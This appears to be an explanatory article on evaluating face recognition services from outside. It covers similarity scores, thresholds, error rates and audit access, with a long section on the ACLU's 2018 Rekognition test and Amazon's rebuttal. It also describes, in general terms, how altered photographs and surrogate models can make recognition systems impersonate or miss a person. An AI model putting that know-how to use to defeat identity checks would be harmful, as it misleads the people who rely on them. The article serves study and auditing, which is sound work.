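# Adversarial testing of face recognition systems through their similarity scores

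## How a face recognition service turns two photographs into a match decision

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to judge whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to search collections of arrest photographs. Several companies sell it as an online service, where the customer sends photographs and gets back either a number for how alike the faces are or a yes or no. The model stays on the company's computers, so outsiders can test how often the service errs, or how easily someone could deliberately mislead it, only by sending photographs and examining the answers.

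Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a face recognition service named Rekognition. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, which describes the version current in October 2024, lists four steps. The software locates the face, cuts out the head and turns it upright, converts the cropped picture into a list of numbers, and compares that list with the one from the other photograph.

### From photograph to template

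The steps before the recognition model make up the front end. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes the usual sequence in deployed systems. A detector finds the face, and the software then estimates the positions of five landmarks (normally the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). It rotates, shifts and rescales the picture until the landmarks are as close as possible to a fixed layout, and crops away the rest. It rescales equally in every direction, which preserves the proportions of the face.

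The recognition model receives only a small, square crop of the photograph that the tester submitted. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that tested 15 standard recognition models and two commercial services with deliberately altered photographs, used crops of 112 by 112 pixels. An alteration that works on the full photograph can lose much of its effect before it reaches the model.

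A neural network then turns the crop into a fixed-length list of numbers called a template, or embedding. *FaceNet* and *ArcFace* are two widely used recognition models, and *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) gives the length as 128 numbers for FaceNet and 512 for ArcFace. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 numbers, which ArcFace reduces to 512. Training adjusts the network so that templates from photographs of the same person lie close together and those from photographs of different people lie far apart. The individual numbers in a template are not measurements of features such as the width of the nose.

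### From two templates to a score

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two templates when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin. For templates a and b of n numbers each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the arrows point the same way. With templates of only two numbers, for example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

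Some systems use the squared distance between the templates instead, where a small number means a close match. For templates of length 1 the two measures carry the same information, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cos(a, b). (In the toy case that is 0.08.)

The same cosine can lead to different match decisions on different models. For each model, Yang and colleagues computed the threshold that best separated same-person from different-person pairs on *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a standard collection of test photographs. Their thresholds, converted from squared distance to cosine, are about 0.28 for ArcFace and 0.42 for FaceNet. A pair with a cosine of 0.35 on both models would therefore be a match on ArcFace but not on FaceNet.

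Commercial services usually report similarity on their own scales. Rekognition's similarity score runs from 0 to 100, and AWS gives no formula for calculating it from two templates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, lists developers' score ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000 in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). It warns that a threshold often holds only for one version of one algorithm. Yang and colleagues found the best thresholds to be 0.326 for Microsoft's service and 51.23 for Tencent's, but these two numbers can't be compared to determine which service is stricter.

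Similarity scores are also not probabilities of a match, according to NIST, so a score of 95 out of 100 does not mean that two photographs are 95% likely to show the same person. AWS is less clear. *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* calls the score a statistical measure of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person and writes it with a percent sign, but adds that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. NIST's reading is safer because how often a score of 95 is wrong depends on who is in the photographs and how many of the pairs compared show different people, and the score includes neither fact.

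### The threshold, and what a tester sees

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, the score at or above which two faces count as a match. Rekognition customers choose their own, and AWS stresses that the service does not decide by itself whether two faces match. Other vendors supply thresholds. Alibaba Cloud documents a comparison service, ZOLOZ, that returns a score from 0 to 100 and a same-person verdict based on a threshold ZOLOZ has set. Face++'s *Face Comparing (1:1)* describes a confidence score that comes with similarity thresholds for interpreting it.

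According to AWS's reference page *CompareFaces*, Rekognition compares the faces in two photographs and returns a rectangle around each face, landmark positions, the angle of the head, the brightness and sharpness of the picture, a confidence value for whether the rectangle contains a face, and the similarity score. An outside tester therefore sees the similarity score and some of the front end's output, but not the aligned crop or the template, which AWS never returns.

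By default, the reply lists a face as a match only if it scores 80 or more, and it lists all other faces without a similarity score. A tester who keeps this default learns only that a low-scoring pair fell below 80. The customer can set the cut-off anywhere from 0 to 100, and lowering it restores the missing scores.

A tester who sees the similarity score has score access, and a tester who sees only yes or no has decision access. Testers with score access can learn much more about the system.

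### Two kinds of error

A genuine pair is two photographs of the same person, and an impostor pair is two photographs of different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above it. Some papers call the FMR the "false accept rate", but NIST notes that the international standard reserves that term for whole transactions, in which a person may get several attempts.

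NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, by the NIST computer scientist Greg Fiumara, describes how the institute measures both: it runs a developer's software on millions of pairs, sorts the scores into a same-person pile and a different-person pile, and counts the errors in each. Ten scores in each pile are enough to show the principle. Take these invented ones, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Genuine pairs: 97, 95, 93, 91, 88, 84, 82, 78, 71, 62
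- Impostor pairs: 85, 74, 66, 58, 51, 44, 39, 30, 22, 15

| Threshold | False non-matches | FNMR | False matches | FMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 1 (the 62) | 10% | 2 (the 85 and the 74) | 20% |
| 80 | 3 (the 78, 71 and 62) | 30% | 1 (the 85) | 10% |
| 90 | 6 (the 88, 84, 82, 78, 71 and 62) | 60% | 0 | 0% |

The photographs, templates and scores are the same in every row, and only the threshold differs. Because one genuine pair scored 62 and one impostor pair scored 85, no threshold gets all twenty pairs right. Raising the threshold can never add a false match or remove a false non-match, so an operator who reduces one type of error generally gets more of the other. This is why Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, told Route Fifty that nobody can state the accuracy of an algorithm as a single percentage (*How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*,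 2018).

The 0% in the last row comes from only ten impostor pairs, so the true FMR could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real products operate at rates far too low to measure with ten pairs. Fiumara's example of a good setting for a phone is one false match in 10,000.

Vendors sometimes report the complements of these rates. AWS uses the true match rate (100% minus the FNMR) and the true non-match rate (100% minus the FMR). It cites a test by the laboratory iBeta that used sharp, well-lit photographs with nothing covering the face. At a threshold of 95, the lowest true non-match rate among six demographic groups was 99.99988%, which is an FMR of about 1.2 in a million.

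In *Comparison Scores*, the vendor Aware defines its score as the negative base-10 logarithm of the FMR, so a threshold of 4 corresponds to one false match in 10,000 impostor pairs and a threshold of 6 to one in a million. According to Aware, the score does not indicate the FNMR, which depends on the quality of the customer's photographs.

### One comparison or a million

Everything so far concerns one-to-one verification, in which the system compares a photograph with one other photograph, as when a phone checks its owner. In a one-to-many search the system compares a new photograph, the probe, with a whole gallery of enrolled photographs and returns the closest candidates. (Strictly, the gallery holds templates and the names or other data attached to them. Rekognition's collections contain no pictures at all.)

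Searching a gallery is harder than comparing two photographs. According to NIST, if the person in the probe is not in the gallery, the system must score every entry low, and one high score is enough to cause a false alarm. In Aware's example of a gallery of one million, a threshold of 6, which looks strict for a single comparison, should produce about one false match per search. A threshold of 7 should produce about one in every ten searches, and a threshold of 8 about one in every hundred.

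Treating a search as a million separate comparisons is a simplification, and NIST cautions that real search systems are considerably more complex. Search therefore has its own error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right entry at or above the threshold. A false match rate from a one-to-one test is a different quantity from a count of wrong names from a search, even when both come from the same product at the same threshold.

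### When somebody alters the photograph

Fiumara states that the FMR and FNMR are based on the assumption that people present themselves as who they are, and that measuring deliberate deception needs separate methods.

In tests that work with image files, the deception is usually a small change to the pixels, and it can have either of two aims. Impersonation starts from an impostor pair and alters one photograph so that the system matches it to the other person. Dodging starts from a genuine pair and alters one photograph so that the system no longer matches it to the person it shows. The attack success rate is the share of altered photographs that achieve their aim at a stated threshold t. With N altered photographs:

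- impersonation success at t = (number of scores at or above t) / N
- dodging success at t = (number of scores below t) / N

Raising the threshold lowers the success rate for impersonation and raises it for dodging. Suppose five altered photographs score 92, 86, 79, 73 and 64. If the aim is impersonation, four of them succeed at a threshold of 70, two at 80 and one at 90. If the aim is dodging, one succeeds at 70, three at 80 and four at 90. An attack success rate is therefore close to meaningless without its threshold, and a wrong threshold distorts both rates. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that in research on protecting photographs from face recognition, paper after paper had reused four thresholds that were too low for the images the researchers used. The error made impersonation look more successful than it was and dodging less so.

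Two further details are needed to interpret a success rate. The first is how many pairs the system gets wrong without any attack. In the ten-score example, three of the ten genuine pairs already fall below 80, so a dodging success rate of 30% at that threshold could occur without any attack. Yang and colleagues' formula counts such pairs as successes. That matters little for their models, which were right on at least 98% of ordinary pairs, but it could matter a lot for blurry photographs.

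The studies also differ in which photograph they compare the altered one with. Yang and colleagues use a second photograph of the same person. For their main dodging measure, Parlayıcı and colleagues use the unaltered original, so the cosine similarity starts at exactly 1 and has further to fall. They also count a dodge as successful if the detector finds no face in the altered photograph, since a system that cannot find a face cannot match it.

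Altering photographs to mislead a model is easiest with full access to that model, which an outside tester lacks. The tester can instead use a surrogate model, a recognition model they own that stands in for the closed system. They alter photographs until the photographs mislead the surrogate, then submit them to the closed system, because an image that misleads one model often misleads others.

### Three ways to run the test

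A tester who has the ten genuine and ten impostor scores from the table still has to decide which threshold to judge the product at, and whether ordinary photographs are the right ones to test it with.

One option is to test the product at its default threshold, because some customers will never change it. At a default of 80, the toy system produces three false non-matches and one false match. Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union publicly disputed this approach in 2018, when the ACLU used Rekognition to search for members of Congress in a database of arrest photographs. Amazon objected that the default of 80 was the wrong setting for public safety, in a post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

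NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (formerly FRVT, as NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains) compares products at a fixed, measured FMR. Each product gets whatever threshold produces that FMR, which removes the problem of incompatible scales. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports, for example, that an Iris ID algorithm had an FNMR of 0.0108 on border photographs at the default FMR of one in a million. In the toy system, a tester who allows no false matches among the ten impostor pairs has to set the threshold above 85, and then at least five of the ten genuine pairs fail.

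Yang and colleagues argue for testing models against an adversary before anyone deploys them where safety is at stake. Their main evidence is that ArcFace and other models with excellent results on ordinary photographs were not substantially harder to mislead with altered ones. If they are right, a low FMR is weak evidence that a model will reject an impostor who can choose the photograph.

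## What scores and match decisions reveal about a system that cannot be inspected

What a tester can learn from these tests depends on whether they have score access or decision access. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) likewise divides attacks into score-based and decision-based ones.

### What a tester can do with scores

Take the ten genuine and ten impostor pairs again. A tester who has all twenty scores, and knows which pairs show the same person, can count both kinds of error at every possible threshold without sending another photograph. These four thresholds give the best trade-offs available:

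| Threshold | FNMR | FMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 86 | 50% | 0% |
| 76 | 20% | 10% |
| 70 | 10% | 20% |
| 60 | 0% | 30% |

Plotting the FMR against the FNMR for every threshold gives the system's error curve. The table omits the default threshold of 80 because it is a poor choice for these photographs. It has the same FMR as 76 (the impostor pair scoring 85 is accepted at both) but wrongly rejects one more genuine pair, which scores 78. A tester who saw only the decisions at 80 could not tell that 76 was better. The two thresholds differ by only one pair, and ten pairs of each kind are too few to choose a real threshold, but the same method works with ten million.

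If a vendor objects that the tester used the wrong threshold, anyone with the stored scores can recompute the error rates at the threshold the vendor prefers. With Rekognition's default reply, this works only for thresholds of 80 or higher.

The curve applies only to one version of one model. AWS's *SearchFaces* reference page, which covers searching a collection, lists a face model version in the reply alongside each similarity score. A tester who doesn't record the version may later be unable to tell whether the product or the photographs changed.

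### Why 90 on one product is not 90 on another

AWS designed Rekognition's score to be low for photographs of different people and high for photographs of the same face. Many different scales would meet that description.

Suppose a second vendor licenses the toy system but squares each score and divides the result by 100 before showing it to customers. The 97 becomes 94.1, the 85 becomes 72.3 and the 78 becomes 60.8. The pairs stay in the same order, so a threshold of 64 on the new scale accepts exactly the pairs that 80 accepted on the old one.

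The general argument is short. Let g be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. Then

s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t)

so the pairs that match at threshold t on the original scale are the pairs that match at g(t) on the new one. Every combination of FMR and FNMR that was available before is still available, and no new ones appear. The error curve is therefore unchanged, and only the threshold attached to each point differs.

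A customer who sets the threshold to 80 on both products gets different results, though. On the squared scale, only pairs that originally scored above 89.4 reach 80. The same model and photographs then give an FNMR of 60% and an FMR of 0%, compared with 30% and 10% on the original scale. To compare two products, a tester has to run the same pairs through both and compare the curves.

The function must be strictly increasing. If a vendor rounds scores to whole numbers or caps them at 99, some image pairs that had different scores now tie, and some points on the curve disappear.

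The same reasoning explains why, as NIST warns, a score is not a probability: a vendor could turn a 99 into a 98 by squaring, without learning anything new about the faces. The mix of genuine and impostor pairs matters too. If π is the share of genuine pairs among all the pairs that the system compares, then the share of declared matches that are correct is

π(1 − FNMR) / [π(1 − FNMR) + (1 − π) FMR]

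Suppose a threshold of 99 gives a false match rate of 0.1% and a false non-match rate of 10%. If half of the pairs compared show the same person, 99.9% of the matches are correct, but if only one pair in 10,000 does, about 8% of the matches are correct.

Amazon's percent signs make it easy to mistake a similarity score for a probability. The wording of AWS's developer guide does too. It calls the threshold the "minimum confidence level" for a match, and many readers will take confidence to mean probability.

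### What a yes or no leaves out

A tester who sees only match decisions at a fixed threshold gets one point on the curve. With the toy system's threshold at 80, the tester learns that the FNMR is 30% and the FMR is 10%, but not what those rates would be at 76 or 90.

The tester also can't see how close each case was. The genuine pairs at 78 and 62 both come back as "no", although a small change in lighting might turn the first into a match and probably not the second. Near misses matter even more with altered photographs. An alteration that raises an impostor pair from 15 to 79 has almost succeeded, but the tester gets the same "no" as for an alteration that did nothing.

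Information theory gives an upper limit on the difference. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A score from 0 to 100 with two decimals can take 10,001 values, so it carries at most log₂(10,001), or about 13.3 bits. Both figures assume that all answers are equally likely, which they never are in practice. If 99% of impostor pairs come back as "no", each decision on an impostor pair carries about 0.08 bits on average. (An attacker benefits from the extra information too, since scores can guide a search for misleading images or help to reconstruct a face.)

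A tester who can change the threshold can use match decisions to recover the score itself. By testing whether the score is at least 50, then at least 25 or 75, and so on, the tester can find any of the 10,001 possible values in 14 comparisons. Rekognition's customers don't need to do this, because they can set the threshold to 0 and read the score.

People who test a finished product from the outside usually see only its final decision. AWS describes how a delivery company might check its drivers. A driver takes a selfie, and Rekognition searches the company's collection and returns possible matches with their scores and identifiers. The company's software then authenticates the driver only if the score exceeds the company's threshold and the identifier is the expected one. A driver who is refused doesn't learn whether the search found nobody, found the right person with too low a score,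 or found somebody else.

### A scale that bunches at its ends

Kim and colleagues treat the score of a commercial service as a sigmoid of the similarity between templates. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. This is an assumption, but it's a useful one for seeing what such a scale does to a test. Take an invented example:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−20(c − 0.35)))

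where c is the cosine similarity.

| Cosine similarity | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 1.80 |
| 0.25 | 11.92 |
| 0.35 | 50.00 |
| 0.45 | 88.08 |
| 0.55 | 98.20 |
| 0.65 | 99.75 |

The cosines are evenly spaced, but the scores cluster near 0 and 100. Raising the cosine from 0.05 to 0.15 adds less than 2 points to the score, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.35 adds 38. All thresholds from 10 to 90 correspond to cosines between about 0.24 and 0.46. If the test contains no impostor pairs in that range, all those thresholds give the same FMR.

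Parlayıcı and colleagues ran into this problem when they submitted 300 impostor pairs of unaltered photographs to Rekognition. The scores averaged 0.94 out of 100 and none exceeded 10, so the measured false match rate was 0% at every threshold from 10 to 90.

That does not mean the true FMR is zero. If the true rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no false match in 300 pairs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Parlayıcı and colleagues use the standard two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

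(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 1.22%

(The 26% quoted earlier for ten pairs is a one-sided bound, with 5% in place of 2.5%. The same method would give 0.99% here.)

The bound is 1.22% at thresholds of both 10 and 90, because there were zero false matches out of 300 at each. The true FMR at 90 can't be higher than at 10, but this follows from the definition of a threshold and would hold for any system. The sample is compatible with an FMR at 80 of either 1% or one in a million. To tell the thresholds apart, a tester needs impostor pairs that score between them, which means testing either far more pairs or pairs of people who look more alike.

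Rekognition may be unusually good at telling people apart, but the low average does not prove it, because a mediocre model could produce the same average if its scale compressed low similarities enough.

The usual way to set a threshold from impostor scores also fails here. To get an FMR of 1%, the tester picks the score that only the top 1% of impostor pairs reach, which is three pairs out of 300. For Rekognition, this gave a threshold of 5.40, far below the default of 80.

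The choice matters a great deal for attack results. Parlayıcı and colleagues also submitted about 100 photographs altered for dodging, in four versions. One method spread a small change evenly over the photograph and another concentrated it on the face. They ran each method in its ordinary form and in a form that took the front end's alignment step into account. The table gives the share of altered photographs that Rekognition failed to match to the original:

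| Threshold | Measured FMR | Spread evenly | Spread evenly, alignment-aware | Concentrated on face | Concentrated, alignment-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.40 | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 7% | 21% |
| 50 | 0% | 5% | 38% | 10% | 53% |
| 80 | 0% | 8% | 54% | 18% | 74% |
| 90 | 0% | 13% | 65% | 32% | 78% |

A researcher could truthfully report that the last version succeeded either 21% or 78% of the time, both at a measured FMR of 0%. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore publish the whole range, which they could do only because they had the scores.

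They also report average scores, which need no threshold. Taking alignment into account lowered the average from 94.1 to 63.0 for the evenly spread change and from 84.6 to 48.8 for the concentrated one. This is good evidence that alignment matters on Rekognition. But rescaling the scores changes their average, though not the error curve, so a drop of 31 points on Rekognition can't be compared with a drop of 31 points on Face++.

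### What queries leave unknown

Even with access to scores, the tester still can't determine why an error happened. If a genuine pair scores 62, the front end may have misplaced the eyes and produced a crooked crop, or the recognition model may have handled a good crop badly. The tester can use the landmark positions that Rekognition returns to spot a gross mistake by the front end, but not to see what the model did with the crop.

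*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) raises a general objection to black-box testing, in which the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. A tester who can't examine the parts of a system separately can't trace a fault to one of them, and so can offer little help to a developer who wants to fix it. The objection applies to both score access and decision access, since both are black-box.

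An outsider also can't find out through AWS's interface which threshold a particular customer uses. A test of Rekognition at a threshold of 80 describes the delivery company's driver check only if the company also uses 80. A tester with access to Rekognition's scores can publish results for all plausible thresholds, but the scores don't show which result applies to the drivers.

It is hardest to learn how the system treats people and photographs that the tester did not submit. Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. Suppose a copy of the toy system behaves identically except that one particular photograph matches everybody. Unless the tester submits that photograph, the two systems return the same answers, however many queries the tester makes.

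Random sampling is one such assumption. If the 300 impostor pairs are a random sample of the pairs that an airport will compare, the 1.22% bound applies to the airport. It does not apply to twins if the sample contained none, or to an adversary who searches for a photograph that the system will wrongly match, because an adversary does not sample at random.

### Whether outside access is enough

Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need more than queries. They want auditors to have white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

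Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors access to a system's weights is strongest for finding deliberate alterations that mislead the system. With the weights, an auditor can compute the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the similarity score, and by how much. An outsider has to estimate the gradient from many queries or use that of a surrogate model. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. If they're right, an outsider's failure to mislead a product is weak evidence that the product is hard to mislead.

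Casper and colleagues also worry that a developer who knows the test cases in advance can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They note that companies have an interest in the outcome. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

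Inspecting the inside of a face recognition model would still leave some questions open. Casper and colleagues hope that understanding a model's internal calculations will give auditors evidence that a type of failure is absent, but acknowledge that doing this thoroughly for large models remains an unsolved problem. Much of their evidence comes from language models, though the point about gradients applies fully to images.

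Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, start from the same question and give black-box access a much larger role. They argue that it should be the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual system. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the learning algorithm and its settings, and the same training procedure can also produce many different models. An auditor who finds few older people in the training photographs can suspect high error rates for older people, but has to run photographs of older people through the finished system to measure those rates. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

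They point out two practical advantages that matter for face recognition. The same test works on every product that accepts the same inputs, whatever model is inside, and still works after the vendor replaces the model. The vendor also doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards to protect those secrets, such as letting auditors work at the developer's premises, but these need the developer's cooperation. They concede that without a legal requirement, developers have strong incentives to limit access.

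An outside test doesn't need the vendor's cooperation. Cen and Alur observe that journalists, non-profits and other third-party auditors sometimes don't notify the organisation they are auditing. They present this as a reason these auditors have so little access, but it also has a benefit, because a vendor who doesn't know which photographs are coming can't adjust the answers to them.

Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box audits when they write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A tester who queries Rekognition tests only Amazon's part of the delivery company's system, not the company's threshold or its drivers' phone cameras. Elsewhere they agree that black-box access is not always sufficient and can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

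The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and much of the remaining disagreement depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it must supply the proof. Parlayıcı and colleagues' results from two commercial services show how much it matters who bears that burden.

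Face++ documents one of its thresholds as having an FMR of 0.1%. At that threshold, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured 1.7% on 300 impostor pairs, or five false matches, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 3.8%. If the presumption is that the documented rate holds, five or more false matches would occur in only about one sample in 65,000, assuming independent pairs. An outsider can reject the claim for photographs like these without seeing any of Face++'s code. (The vendor may still be right about the photographs it used itself.)

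Suppose a vendor has to prove an FMR of at most 0.1% and offers Rekognition's result of no false matches in 300 pairs. A system with an FMR of exactly 0.1% would produce that result 74% of the time, and one with an FMR of 0.5% would still produce it 22% of the time, so the result falls far short of proof. Amazon could instead offer the much lower rates from iBeta's test, but those apply only to a threshold of 95 and to favourable photographs.

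## Testing at the default setting: the ACLU's test of Amazon Rekognition and Amazon's reply

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, tested Rekognition as any customer could, at a cost of $12.33. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU built a gallery from 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for every current member of the House and Senate, using public photographs of them. The ACLU kept Amazon's default settings, so Rekognition returned only faces that scored 80 or more. For 28 members, it returned a photograph of somebody else.

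Three of the 28 were senators and 25 were representatives. They included Republicans and Democrats, and men and women of all ages. Jacob Snow, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, worried that a police officer might see a false match to an old weapons arrest and expect danger when approaching an innocent person. He called on Congress to suspend police use of face recognition.

The ACLU searched for people it did not expect to find in the gallery, so the only possible error was a match to someone else. The test therefore did not measure how often Rekognition finds a person who is in the gallery, which an operator also needs to know before choosing a threshold.

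### The case for testing at 80, and the case against

The ACLU tested at 80 because that is Rekognition's default setting. In its answer to Amazon's criticism, the ACLU pointed out that Amazon gives all customers the same default without asking what they want Rekognition for. Amazon's website also showed a confidence score of 80% in an illustration of "Face-Based User Verification". The ACLU added that an unnamed independent expert had verified the test, and that the set-up resembled how a sheriff's office in Oregon searched its own arrest photographs.

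That office, in Washington County, had described its system on Amazon's blog a year earlier. In *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement*, Adzima (2017) explains how he loaded 300,000 arrest photographs into Rekognition and built a web page and a phone app that requested up to five results per search. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* says this tutorial set the threshold at 85, well below the level Amazon later called acceptable for police.

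The phone app's code sets the threshold at 0.85, but Rekognition's scale runs from 0 to 100, so that setting would let almost any face through. The web page's code sets no threshold, which would leave it at the default. Adzima probably meant 85, but a police force that copied his code could have ended up with a far lower threshold. The police tutorial, which Amazon published, did not advise setting the threshold at 95 or 99.

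Amazon's answer was that the threshold has to suit the use. Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software* printed its first statement, of 26 July, in full. Amazon considered 80 acceptable for photographs of hot dogs, chairs and animals, and for other social media uses, but not for identifying people with reasonable certainty. It said that it guided police customers to use at least 95, and that in practice people almost always reviewed the results and made the decision themselves. (The statement also explained the threshold as the percentage likelihood that Rekognition had found a match, which is the misreading NIST warns against.)

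A day later, Matt Wood, who ran AWS's machine learning business, wrote in a blog post excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that Amazon "continue[d]" to recommend a threshold of at least 99 for police. He said police should then treat a match as only one piece of evidence among others. The ACLU of Northern California replied that Amazon had gone from 80 to 95 to 99 within 48 hours.

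In a remark that AWS still quotes, Wood compared Rekognition to an oven, saying nobody should throw one away just because someone could set the temperature wrong and burn the pizza. He thought governments could reasonably specify the threshold for police use. He is right that no single threshold can suit both a family photo album and a criminal investigation. But the default matters more for Rekognition than for an oven, because a cook can see that the pizza has burned, while an officer may have no way of knowing that a match is wrong.

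The ACLU also had an objection that applied at any threshold. In comments the ACLU published, Snow argued that raising the threshold would not remove the danger and might increase it, because the police could use face recognition to track protesters and immigrants, and a more accurate system would track them better.

### Amazon's rerun

Amazon ran a similar test itself. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes Wood as writing that the misidentification rate dropped to zero even though the gallery was 30 times larger than the ACLU's. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports a threshold of 99 and a gallery more than 30 times the size of the ACLU's, which means more than 750,000 faces.

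This is better evidence than zero false matches in 300 pairs, because each search involves so many comparisons. If Amazon searched for the same 535 people, the upper limit of the 95% interval used earlier is a false match in 0.69% of searches. Each search covers 750,000 faces, so that limit is about 9 false matches per billion comparisons.

But Amazon changed the gallery as well as the threshold. According to Biometric Update, Wood suggested that the ACLU's choice of photographs might have skewed its result. If so, some of the improvement may be due to the different photographs. A cleaner experiment would have kept the ACLU's gallery and raised only the threshold.

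The ACLU could have done this without running another search. Rekognition returns a score with every match, so the ACLU could have counted how many of the 28 still matched at 95 and at 99. Amazon's objection was correct for this gallery if none still matched at 99, and mostly irrelevant if ten did. Snow did not publish the scores or the photographs, or say who was in the gallery.

Wood complained about this, as Gizmodo Australia reports, and the complaint is fair. But Amazon's account has a similar gap. Wood reported on false matches but not on false non-matches, so his result doesn't show how many people in the gallery Rekognition would miss at a threshold of 99.

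Amazon kept blaming the testers in 2019. AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, by its policy chief Michael Punke, claimed that outside groups had refused to make their data and test settings public. POGO's *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, says this was false of researchers at MIT, whose method had been public for about a year. The MIT study had tested how Rekognition classified faces by traits such as sex, which is a different function from matching faces, but Amazon had responded with the same recommendation that police use a threshold of 99 for searches.

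In that answer, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Amazon argued that accuracy is not an absolute measure like the score on a maths exam and must be read alongside the confidence of each prediction. This is sound as a general point, but it applies equally to Amazon's own result of zero.

### One in 19, or two in a million

The ACLU's 535 searches produced 28 false matches, a rate of 5.2%. Each search compared a member of Congress with 25,000 photographs, so the test made 535 × 25,000 = 13,375,000 comparisons, with 2.09 false matches per million. Critics and defenders of Rekognition can therefore both cite accurate figures from the same test, since it misidentified about one in 19 members but got about 99.9998% of its comparisons right.

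To get from one figure to the other, suppose that every comparison of two different people has the same chance of producing a false match, the FMR, and that the comparisons are independent. The chance that one comparison comes out right is then 1 − FMR, and the chance that all N comparisons in a search come out right is (1 − FMR)ᴺ. The chance that a search returns at least one wrong person is therefore

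1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

With N = 25,000, a result of 5.23% requires an FMR of 2.15 per million, slightly more than 2.09 because the ACLU counted each member once, even if two or more gallery photographs matched. At 2.15 per million, one would expect 28.8 false matches shared among 28 members.

Keeping the FMR at 2.15 per million and changing only the size of the gallery gives:

| Photographs in the gallery | Searches that return a wrong person |
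| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 25,000 (the ACLU's test) | 5.2% |
| 300,000 (Washington County) | 47.5% |
| 750,000 (about the size of Amazon's rerun) | 80.1% |

If the formula held exactly, nearly half of all searches for people who were not in the sheriff's gallery would still return a match at the default threshold of 80. The formula also makes Amazon's result of zero false matches look more impressive, since at that threshold a gallery the size of Amazon's might have produced false matches for more than 400 members of Congress.

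The assumptions are only approximately true. Some faces have many look-alikes and others have few, and an arrest gallery may hold several photographs of the same person. This doesn't affect the 5.2%, which the ACLU observed directly, but it can change the larger figures a great deal. Suppose that all the false matches fall on one tenth of the members, who have unusually common faces. To produce the ACLU's 5.2%, 52% of that tenth must match somebody in a gallery of 25,000. In a gallery of 300,000, practically all of them would, so the ACLU's result is consistent with a total of only 10% as well as with 47.5%.

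The same formula casts some doubt on the threshold of 95 that Amazon first recommended. In the iBeta test that AWS cites, the highest FMR among the six demographic groups at that threshold was about 1.2 per million. A system with that rate would return a wrong person in 3% of searches of the ACLU's gallery and 30% of searches of the sheriff's. These figures are rough, because iBeta used different photographs and probably a different version of Rekognition, and the rate comes from the worst of the six groups. Still, AWS itself warns that collections with more people carry a higher risk of look-alikes and require more care in the final decision.

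### Did the test show racial bias?

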